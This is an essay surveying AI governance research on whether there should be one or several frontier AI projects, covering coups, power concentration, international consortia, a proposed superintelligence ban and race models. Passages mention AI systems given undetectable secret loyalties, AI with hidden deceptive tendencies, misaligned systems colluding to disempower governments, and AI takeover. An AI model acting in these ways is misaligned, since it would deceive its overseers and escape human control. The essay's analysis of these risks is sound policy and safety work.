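Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares how a single project and several competing ones would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security. Hadshar and Davidson call it a rough research note and updated it in March 2025. It addresses the number of projects within the West, so a conclusion in favour of several would support competition among American firms but would not show that every middle power should have a frontier laboratory.

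Hadshar and Davidson think that merging Western developers into a single project would reduce racing less than it seems, because teams inside the project might race each other, and regulation could slow down separate firms without merging them. Amodei argues that competition can also reward caution. Firms have a motive to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and they will build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. That last condition is hard to meet, because customers can notice a rude chatbot much more easily than a hidden tendency to deceive.

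Merging the American laboratories could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. If combining the laboratories and their compute speeds up American work, the lead grows, which leaves more time to slow down later. But a large American project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own projects in reply, and do it more efficiently. It might also try to hold the American project back by force, for example by blockading Taiwan, where the chips come from. Even if the merger succeeded, a government that had justified it by the need to beat China would find it politically awkward to announce a pause when the pause mattered most.

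Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that centralisation would concentrate power. One reason is that a single project would have more resources and no Western rival with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. Competing firms sell better products sooner and more cheaply to avoid losing customers, but a monopolist could keep its best systems for itself, leaving everyone else weaker relative to the project. A president with limited time could also supervise one project much more closely than five, which would leave fewer independent centres of power if the president and the project's leaders decided to act together.

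Careful design could reduce the danger. The project might train the basic models and let many companies adapt and sell them, or the law might forbid it to lobby politicians or buy media companies. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules weaker than competition, because a firm with rivals has to sell its products to survive, while a monopolist would share its technology only as long as the policy lasted. They have seen no plan that convinces them a centralised project would keep to its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

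Information security is the least certain of the three. Merging would leave fewer security systems to defend and would bring government help, but it would also make the target more valuable, so attackers would start earlier and try harder. The government could instead provide strong security to several firms, or require it of them. Hadshar and Davidson distinguish between weak attackers, many of whom better security would stop, and China, which has great resources and would be the most provoked by a centralised project. Centralisation is therefore more likely to stop small groups and minor states from getting stolen models than to stop China.

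Their strongest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess is that it is "probably net bad", because they expect its benefits to be small and outweighed by the added concentration of power. That guess could change if the government proved unable to secure several firms or regulate a race between them, or if China lacked the compute to respond to an American merger. It also depends heavily on the weight they give to each danger. They put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who puts it at 50 percent and thinks a single project would be more careful could accept the rest of their analysis and reach the opposite conclusion.

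Hadshar and Davidson disagree with the many supporters of a national project who claim that centralisation will happen anyway. Rising training costs push towards fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If a frontier system costs $100 billion to develop and the market brings in $250 billion, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. Competition would probably lower prices, so the market would have to be somewhat larger than in this example. A government can also use projects for defence without owning them, by signing contracts with several.

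The note also suggests a law requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) of its best one. The leader would keep its newest system but could not get far ahead. This would work between firms under one government, but the US government seems very unlikely to order the same sale to China.

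### How a small group might take over

Hadshar and Davidson base their verdict on the danger that a few people could use AI to seize a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three things that would make this easier. A head of state or a company could build AI workers and soldiers that are loyal to one person. Somebody could give AI systems a secret loyalty that testers fail to detect. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI abilities that help with a coup, such as designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking. Ordinary coups need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and many have failed because those people refused. A leader with a loyal AI workforce would need far fewer soldiers and officials to cooperate.

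In a summary of the report, Davidson compares a coup using AI with a takeover by AI itself. In both cases people develop superhuman AI and it seizes power, but in a coup it does so for the small group that controls it. Making AI obedient therefore removes the danger of an AI takeover but not of a coup. Davidson thinks the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might be to take over the leading AI country first and expand from there, so a coup in that country also matters for every other country's security.

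Having more developers mainly reduces the risk from exclusive access to advanced AI, because a plotter's AI would face AI of similar strength controlled by others. It would help less against a president who commands the army legally and fills it with personally loyal machines. Models at many firms could also share a secret loyalty if they were all built on the same compromised open model. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend rules for the legitimate use of AI and technical measures to enforce them, as well as giving several independent actors the means to resist.

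In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, in which a writer who signs as nonplus estimates these dangers. The article gives about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. The most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company.

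Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because such a person has to get past the government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June fit that reasoning. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes two ways this check could fail after an intelligence explosion. The army and the police might come to depend on the leading company's AI for protection, or the company might keep its best system secret and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

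These figures are one person's careful judgement. They combine direct gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Small changes in such inputs can change the result a great deal. If a route to power requires four steps and each has a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole route has a 24 percent chance. That falls to 13 percent if each step has a 60 percent chance, and rises to 41 percent if each has an 80 percent chance. The figures also depend on the two assumptions. Someone who sees only an even chance that both hold should count about 12 percentage points of overall risk from these routes, and then consider separately what happens when AI does not obey anyone.

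The estimate is useful mainly for its ranking of routes, which does not clearly favor either side of the argument about concentration. Amodei wants to preserve the democracies' lead because he fears that an autocracy could overtake them, but fear of an alliance between a president and a company is a reason to avoid a national project. Merging the American laboratories might make it less likely that an autocracy takes the lead but also give an ambitious president the partner that such an alliance requires. The threshold of 25 people also leaves out a ruling party or a class of owners with several thousand members, which most people would still regard as a severe concentration of power.

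*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country accounts for more than about a quarter of the world's output, and no company accounts for even 1 percent. A world in which twenty-five people controlled everything would be different in kind from today's.

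### Competition, autocracy and collusion

Critics reply that competition can take control away from everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a coup or an AI rebellion. Governments and companies have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI replaces people in these roles, governments and companies lose that reason to serve them, and those that hold back from replacing people fall behind competitors that don't. People can't easily use politics to protect their place in the economy either, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on influencing politics.

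In a balance of power between militaries that use AI, each side's strength is supposed to protect the world from the other. But it also prevents both from keeping people in charge, because a general who insists that a human approve every shot may lose to one who lets machines decide. This is also a serious problem for Zuckerberg's optimistic argument that new technologies have always led to more widely shared prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that history but answer that it depended on employers and states needing human labour.

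Duettmann, who lists such traps among the main dangers of a multipolar world, hopes AI can help people escape them. A personal AI agent could search for partners, negotiate for its owner and help enforce the deal. Duettmann cites work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read one another's code. Two such programs can each verify that the other will cooperate, which two suspicious governments cannot do. But a large neural network is far harder to read than a short program, and a state could show its rival one system while using another. A monopoly on AI development would not remove the pressure to compete either. If one company sold the same AI to every bank and army, they would still compete to replace their staff with it. Only an authority that also controlled how others used AI could end the competition, and that is much closer to Bostrom's singleton than to Amodei's few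 firms.

A balance of power between states can also leave each of them a dictatorship. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that obedient AI could make states unaccountable to their citizens and more stably totalitarian than any in the past. In a world of five AI powers, the five rulers might be safe from each other and have nothing to fear from the public. Having several states does still leave people somewhere to flee to, unlike a global dictatorship, and a free country can publish what its neighbour censors. But both benefits depend on at least one of the powers staying free, which requires courts, elections and independent developers at home, not more AI powers abroad.

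Governments, firms and AI systems could all collude. Two governments that dominate AI might find it easier to divide the world than to restrain each other, which is part of what Bengio fears. A few large firms might agree to keep prices high or to hide a fault their systems share. Cotra expects rival armies to rely on AI trained in broadly similar ways. If the American and Chinese systems both turned out to be misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they did not share a goal. The commenter on Duettmann's post hopes that systems of unrelated design would be less likely to collude. That may be right, but adding developers would then help only if they used different methods.

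Cotra also doubts that anyone can deliberately keep several companies equally advanced, because their progress would be difficult to control precisely. A tighter race also leaves each company less time to make its systems safe. Cotra would rather require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep its best AI to itself. Companies would also have to train their models to put the law above the company's orders, and outside inspectors would verify compliance with both rules. These rules would provide some of what supporters of multipolar development want, even with only a few developers, provided that the inspectors and the government behind them were not part of the conspiracy.

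## The case for one shared project, or for a common halt

A single developer has nobody to race, and several developers can check one another. Some researchers think governments could have both advantages if they jointly owned one developer. Others would prefer that nobody build the most powerful systems, at least until scientists know how to control them. Both ideas depend on governments reaching a kind of agreement they have never made before.

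### One developer, nine founders

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, contains an unusually concrete design for joint ownership. MacAskill calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. He presents it as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong.

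MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would have a monopoly on developing it. Member countries would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approved and inspectors checked that the model was not learning to automate AI research. Smaller models would stay legal. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. That would probably bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this because he wants the project to have a lead big enough to allow pauses. Aschenbrenner also wants such a lead, but would give it to one country.

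The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries and large companies could buy shares later. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip factories, because MacAskill hopes that China will join.

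The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not attacked members or trained models above the limit without permission. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale, but companies that bought shares would get profits but no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including what principles the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

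MacAskill adds a draft treaty in plain language. It offers countries in good standing a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would refuse all AI-related trade with everyone else. They would have to replace the arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but does not require the founders' consent. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, which carries no votes, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision alone. A lawyer could fix this by changing one line, but without that change the allies could lose their influence over major decisions.

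Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made an earlier and more exclusive proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the world's only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a global moratorium on all other such work. The moratorium would not cover narrow AI, and the signatories would share the benefits equitably. *Taking control* (2023) adds a global cap on compute, an isolated computer network and security clearances for staff. The consortium would study how to control powerful systems, and world leaders and experts would decide when it was safe to go further. This plan is therefore closer to a halt than MacAskill's project, which would set out to build superintelligence. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside political feasibility, which is MacAskill's first requirement and the reason his design gives the United States a majority.

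### Why a satellite consortium

People who propose a joint AI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is another useful model, because AGI will probably serve mainly commercial purposes rather than military or scientific ones. Communications satellites were also a commercial technology with strategic value. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

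The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules prevented its share from falling below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent of the votes, so they required some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

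Intelsat also shows that a country may share a technology in which it has a large lead. The United States did so even though no ally put much pressure on it and the Europeans realised that they could not build a rival system. American leaders wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and they did not want the telephone company AT&T to have a monopoly. They also needed other countries to build ground stations, or at least to permit them.

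The comparison with satellites is weakest on military power. Armed forces set up their own satellite systems, so the United States never had to share control of its military satellites. A shared AGI project would give allies a say over the technology that might decide the next war. But the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips.

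Intelsat's later history might also put off an American president. The first agreements were temporary, and the permanent ones that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent. MacAskill's treaty also provides for a renegotiation, which gives allies good reason to sign but means the United States may later lose its majority.

### Whether the strongest member would share, and keep sharing

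MacAskill thinks the United States might join an international project to split the costs, recruit foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The other democracies could form a coalition first and bargain together, perhaps by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment, sell it to China, or build their own AGI programme. He admits these threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close and a rival's AGI could leave them powerless. He also thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity than to expect an intelligence explosion, and that this makes an international project less likely.

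At the United Nations in September 2026, President Donald Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If he believes both statements, he has little reason to give eight allies a veto.

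MacAskill presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, so China could join only later. It would have to buy a minority stake in an American-led organisation and stop its own frontier training, or lose AI-related trade. The Soviet Union faced a milder version of this choice and in 1971 launched a rival, Intersputnik, which stayed small. China would start from a stronger position because it has many capable developers. If it refused, the project would still unite the democracies, but they would be in a race with China. A project led by the United Nations would probably include China, but MacAskill expects it to be harder to create and vulnerable to vetoes in the Security Council.

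The members would also need protection from the United States. Half of the data centres would be on American soil, and every founder would have access to a switch that could shut them all down. The project would encrypt its models' weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders consented. MacAskill says this depends on whether it is technically feasible. A model has to be usable while it runs, and somebody with physical control of the building might copy it then or disconnect the switch. The companies doing the work would probably be American too, and the orders of June 2026 showed how quickly Washington can direct such companies.

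The list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model, but the draft does not make clear whether using a model inside the project counts as deployment. If it does not, the American majority could use an undeployed system to help design its successor. A general safety policy, which would need two-thirds of the votes, might prevent this, but only if it covered internal use.

These rules would matter far more if the project ended up governing the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how that could happen. The project would have to decide whom its AGI obeys, and the obvious answer is its own board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board might have a decisive strategic advantage, even if nobody had founded the project to gain one. The note does not claim this will happen, since progress might be slow enough for competitors to catch up.

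This possibility is one of Forethought's reasons for preferring several governments to one, and temporary rules to permanent ones. Forethought also recommends fixed voting shares, because a country might otherwise multiply its votes by creating digital citizens. It favours a coalition of democracies over a global democracy. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to take part in the project.

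The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. Forethought replies that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while including everyone else multiplies it by only another ten or so. That is a reasonable way to measure the danger of dictatorship, but it is little comfort to India or Brazil, which would have to trust a promise from a government they had no part in choosing.

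### When stopping is in a state's own interest

The other option is for nobody to build past a certain point. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that a state would not always gain by cheating on such a halt. Critics usually claim that it would, even if every state preferred a halt.

Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses to race or pause. A state that develops superintelligence safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival does so safely, it gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both states *C*. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it does win, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe. If a state wins with probability *p*, and *s* and *r* are the chances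 that its own system and its rival's would be safe, its expected payoff is

*p*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*)[*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*].

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause, then under the formulas it has about an 82 percent chance of winning, worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). When *C* is above about 1.6, that is less than 0.5, so neither state gains by cheating. But a state whose rival is already racing would pause only if *C* were above about 8.9.

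Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "strategic worlds". When the two states are equal and *C* is below 1.6, they are in Preemption, and both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead. If the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time when both made the same choice, then for *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6 it pauses while the laggard races to catch up. With the same lead and *C* above 3.6, both pause without having to trust each other.

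A large lead has mixed effects on a common halt. The laggard has to fear catastrophe more before it will stop, because racing is its best chance of winning. But the frontrunner can stop first with less risk of being overtaken.

The conditions for a pause also depend on what the winner gains and how uncertain the technology is, as the formulas for two equal states show.

| Conditions | A joint pause is stable above | A state would pause alone above |
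|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 2.2 |

A government's *C* may be below 1.6, even though human extinction is surely worse than a victory is good. When the winner takes everything, the model assigns a payoff of zero to a state that loses safely, so a government that considers subjugation by its rival almost as bad as extinction has a *C* close to zero and will race. A government that doesn't believe the risk is as high as 15 percent may also race, because at a risk of 5 percent, a joint pause between equals needs a *C* of about 2.9.

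Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about AI. Their evidence about governments includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. They also cite a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and polling in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable, but these are evidence about the public. They expect adding more states to the game would make a pause harder to sustain, so people who want a common halt have a reason to want few developers in the meantime.

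In the model, "pause" means developing superintelligence slowly and safely, since somebody always builds it in the end and a state that pauses can still win. The result therefore supports an agreement to slow down better than it supports a permanent ban. If one state gave up for good while its rival raced, it would face the same 15 percent risk of catastrophe from the rival's system as it would have faced in the race, with no chance of winning. In this model, racing would be better for it at any value of *C*. A permanent ban by one country makes sense only if it persuades or forces the others to stop.

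### A ban before Congress

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to release a model. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

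The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than most writers do. It includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also outlaws any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction and to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so the bill would apparently outlaw systems that companies already use.

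Sanders and Casar argue that their bill to ban artificial superintelligence holds companies to their own promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards. It also says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

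Critics who take the danger seriously object mainly to America stopping alone. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent unilateral ban. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad, but its domestic ban would not depend on them. The game gives some support to an American pause while the lead over China is large, and almost none to a permanent American ban that China ignores.

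In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs better AI) and hoped it might attract Republicans. MacAskill's treaty would restrict the same ability but allow the project itself to develop it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to limit only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Another note combines a halt with shared government. Once AI crossed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause for a month and call other countries together to draft treaties. By comparison, negotiators needed more than two years to agree on the text of Intelsat's permanent treaty, which dealt only with satellites.

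### Answers to the other camps, and what inspectors would have to check

People who want few developers worry about careless builders and about losing the lead to an autocracy. A shared project would meet both concerns if it pooled the democracies' resources, although more governments would have access to its secrets and could slow its decisions. Supporters of many developers fear domination, and the project would rely on members' votes and off switches, rather than rival developers, to prevent it. That might be enough for the founding countries, but those outside would face a more powerful monopoly than any one state could build.

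A common halt would end the race, and nobody could use superintelligence to rule the rest. But advocates of concentration worry that a single cheater would win everything, because the honest states would have stopped. A halt would also leave today's models and data centres where they are, mostly in the United States. Middle powers that want sovereign AI might see it as a treaty that preserves the existing order. Many countries without nuclear weapons see the non-proliferation regime the same way.

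MacAskill's project would need ways to verify that no outsider was training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations and to monitor its own members. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent efficiency, 200,000 of them would pass the limit in just under five months, and China probably has the equivalent of ten times that many. Inspectors would therefore have to know where large numbers of chips are and what they are used for. The limit would also have to fall as better algorithms reduced the computation needed for the same abilities, and MacAskill's draft allows the project to change it. The smaller founders would also need continuous proof that the United States had not copied the weights or disabled their switches.

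A complete halt needs no such check on a host country, and inspectors who found a forbidden training run would not have to ask whether anyone had approved it. But they would have to find every forbidden run, including any that a military was hiding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full example treaty, accepts that verification could leak sensitive information and that a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that racing is more dangerous.

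To enforce the American bill's list of traits abroad, inspectors would have to test the models themselves, because counting chips would not show whether a model can deceive people or automate research. A government that suspected the inspectors of spying would have good reason to refuse the tests.

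## Whether more competitors make the race more dangerous

Unless governments agree on a shared project or a halt, developers will keep competing, and the number of competitors may affect how careful each one is. The repeated-draws calculation assumed that every project had the same fixed risk of catastrophe, but in formal models of AI races that risk can vary with the competition.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

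In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

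A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity *e* is how much the teams mind losing to each other, from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to μ, so a larger μ makes skill matter more compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which can make up for any difference in skill if μ is 1 but not if μ is 6.

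Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the added chance of disaster if the team wins, which is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, that is, when

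*se*/μ = 1/*n*, or *s* = μ/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*) when μ is below *en*, and zero otherwise. With *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Each of the five is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but skimping on safety improves its chances of winning by as much as it would with two teams. Reducing enmity helps most when there are few teams. Halving *e* eliminates the risk for two teams but only lowers it to 60 percent for five.

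### When teams know how good they are

More teams can also make the race safer, as Armstrong and colleagues found when they let each team know its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win anyway and takes every precaution. Only a team with a capability below *en* − *e* + 1 cuts corners. If μ is at least as large as that threshold, the risk of disaster is

(*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)μⁿ).

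With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, this comes to about 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. The most capable team wins, so there is danger only if that team is below the threshold. With two teams the threshold is 1.5, and both fall below it one time in 16. With five teams the threshold rises to 3, but all five fall below it only one time in 32. Each of the five teams is therefore more likely to cut corners, but the winner is less likely to be weak enough to do so.

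This exception does not hold for large numbers of teams. For ten teams, the formula gives a disaster risk of 3.8 percent. With twenty, even the most capable team possible would cut corners, and the risk reaches 46 percent. The exception also disappears when skill matters little, as the table of disaster risks shows.

| What each team knows | Two teams (*e* = 1, μ = 1) | Five teams (*e* = 1, μ = 1) | Two teams (*e* = 0.5, μ = 6) | Five teams (*e* = 0.5, μ = 6) |
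|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of precaution depends on its lead over the runner-up. If *e* = 0.5, a lead of half a point is enough for the leader to take every precaution, because the runner-up could overtake it only by taking more risk than it would accept. Adding teams makes a narrow lead more likely. The chance of a lead under half a point is 16 percent with two teams and 35 percent with five.

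Information raises the risk in this model because a capable team that learns a rival is close behind gives up precautions it would have kept if it had known only its own strength. Total ignorance is the safest condition in the model, but AI companies are far from ignorant of each other's progress. They publish test scores, and outside firms rank their AI models within days, although the companies keep their newest systems private.

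### Putting numbers on extra competitors

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the 2013 model does not explain why anyone invests in AI. Economists have since built models that explain more of that decision. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of "doom" rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

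The effect of an extra competitor in this model also depends on who it is. A publicly funded project that cared more about safety than speed could lower the total risk and encourage private firms to be more cautious. A middle power's public AI programme could therefore reduce risk, provided that other developers believe it is not trying to be first. A government that wants frontier AI in order to keep up with its rivals will find it hard to promise that it is not racing them.

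*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference the number of laboratories could make. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, and finishing early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize.

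| | Compute spent on capability research | Time to the end of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75 percent for three laboratories is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table is therefore evidence of the direction of the effect, but not of the real chance of catastrophe. It also leaves out the extra draws from the urn, because Gan holds the industry's total hazard fixed for any given pace of research, so all of the increase comes from the laboratories' behaviour. When Gan instead gives each laboratory its own fixed hazard, adding laboratories can make each one slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

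In this model a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. With *N* laboratories, the amount it demands is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three laboratories this comes to 8.3 percent a month, of which the prize accounts for 7.5. With one laboratory the prize term disappears and only *r* remains, which is also the threshold under a common rule. A monopoly and a crowd that obeys a binding rule are thus equally safe in this model. And if finishing early were half as decisive, three laboratories would have a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, a slightly better result than removing one of them.

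Requiring more safety work would reduce the risk less than one might expect. If every laboratory had to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5, the risk with three laboratories would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because they would put all their remaining compute into racing. Full openness would reduce the risk more. If all laboratories published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Zuckerberg could cite this in favour of open AI, but Gan points out that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals.

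### Games in which rivals can slow down

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at the rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at the rate β as its rival's does.

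The result depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that sums up how dangerous racing is. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace permanently. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a policy of racing regardless of what the other firm does no longer makes sense, and pacing is stable. Between the two values, either could happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances faster, at *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms hold back at a much lower hazard. In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone.

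Fiercer rivalry sometimes reduces the danger, because firms gain little from advancing together and so find a mutual slowdown more attractive. If rivalry (β) rises from 1 to 1.5 and the hazard is constant, the lower cutoff halves to 0.25. In the 2013 model, where no competitor could respond to another's restraint by holding back too, enmity only did harm.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its newest models for six months and *g* is 0.5, it can secretly build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would shorten that delay. This is compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two theoretical models cover different kinds of information. A developer has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it can slow down more safely if it has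 proof that the rival has done so.

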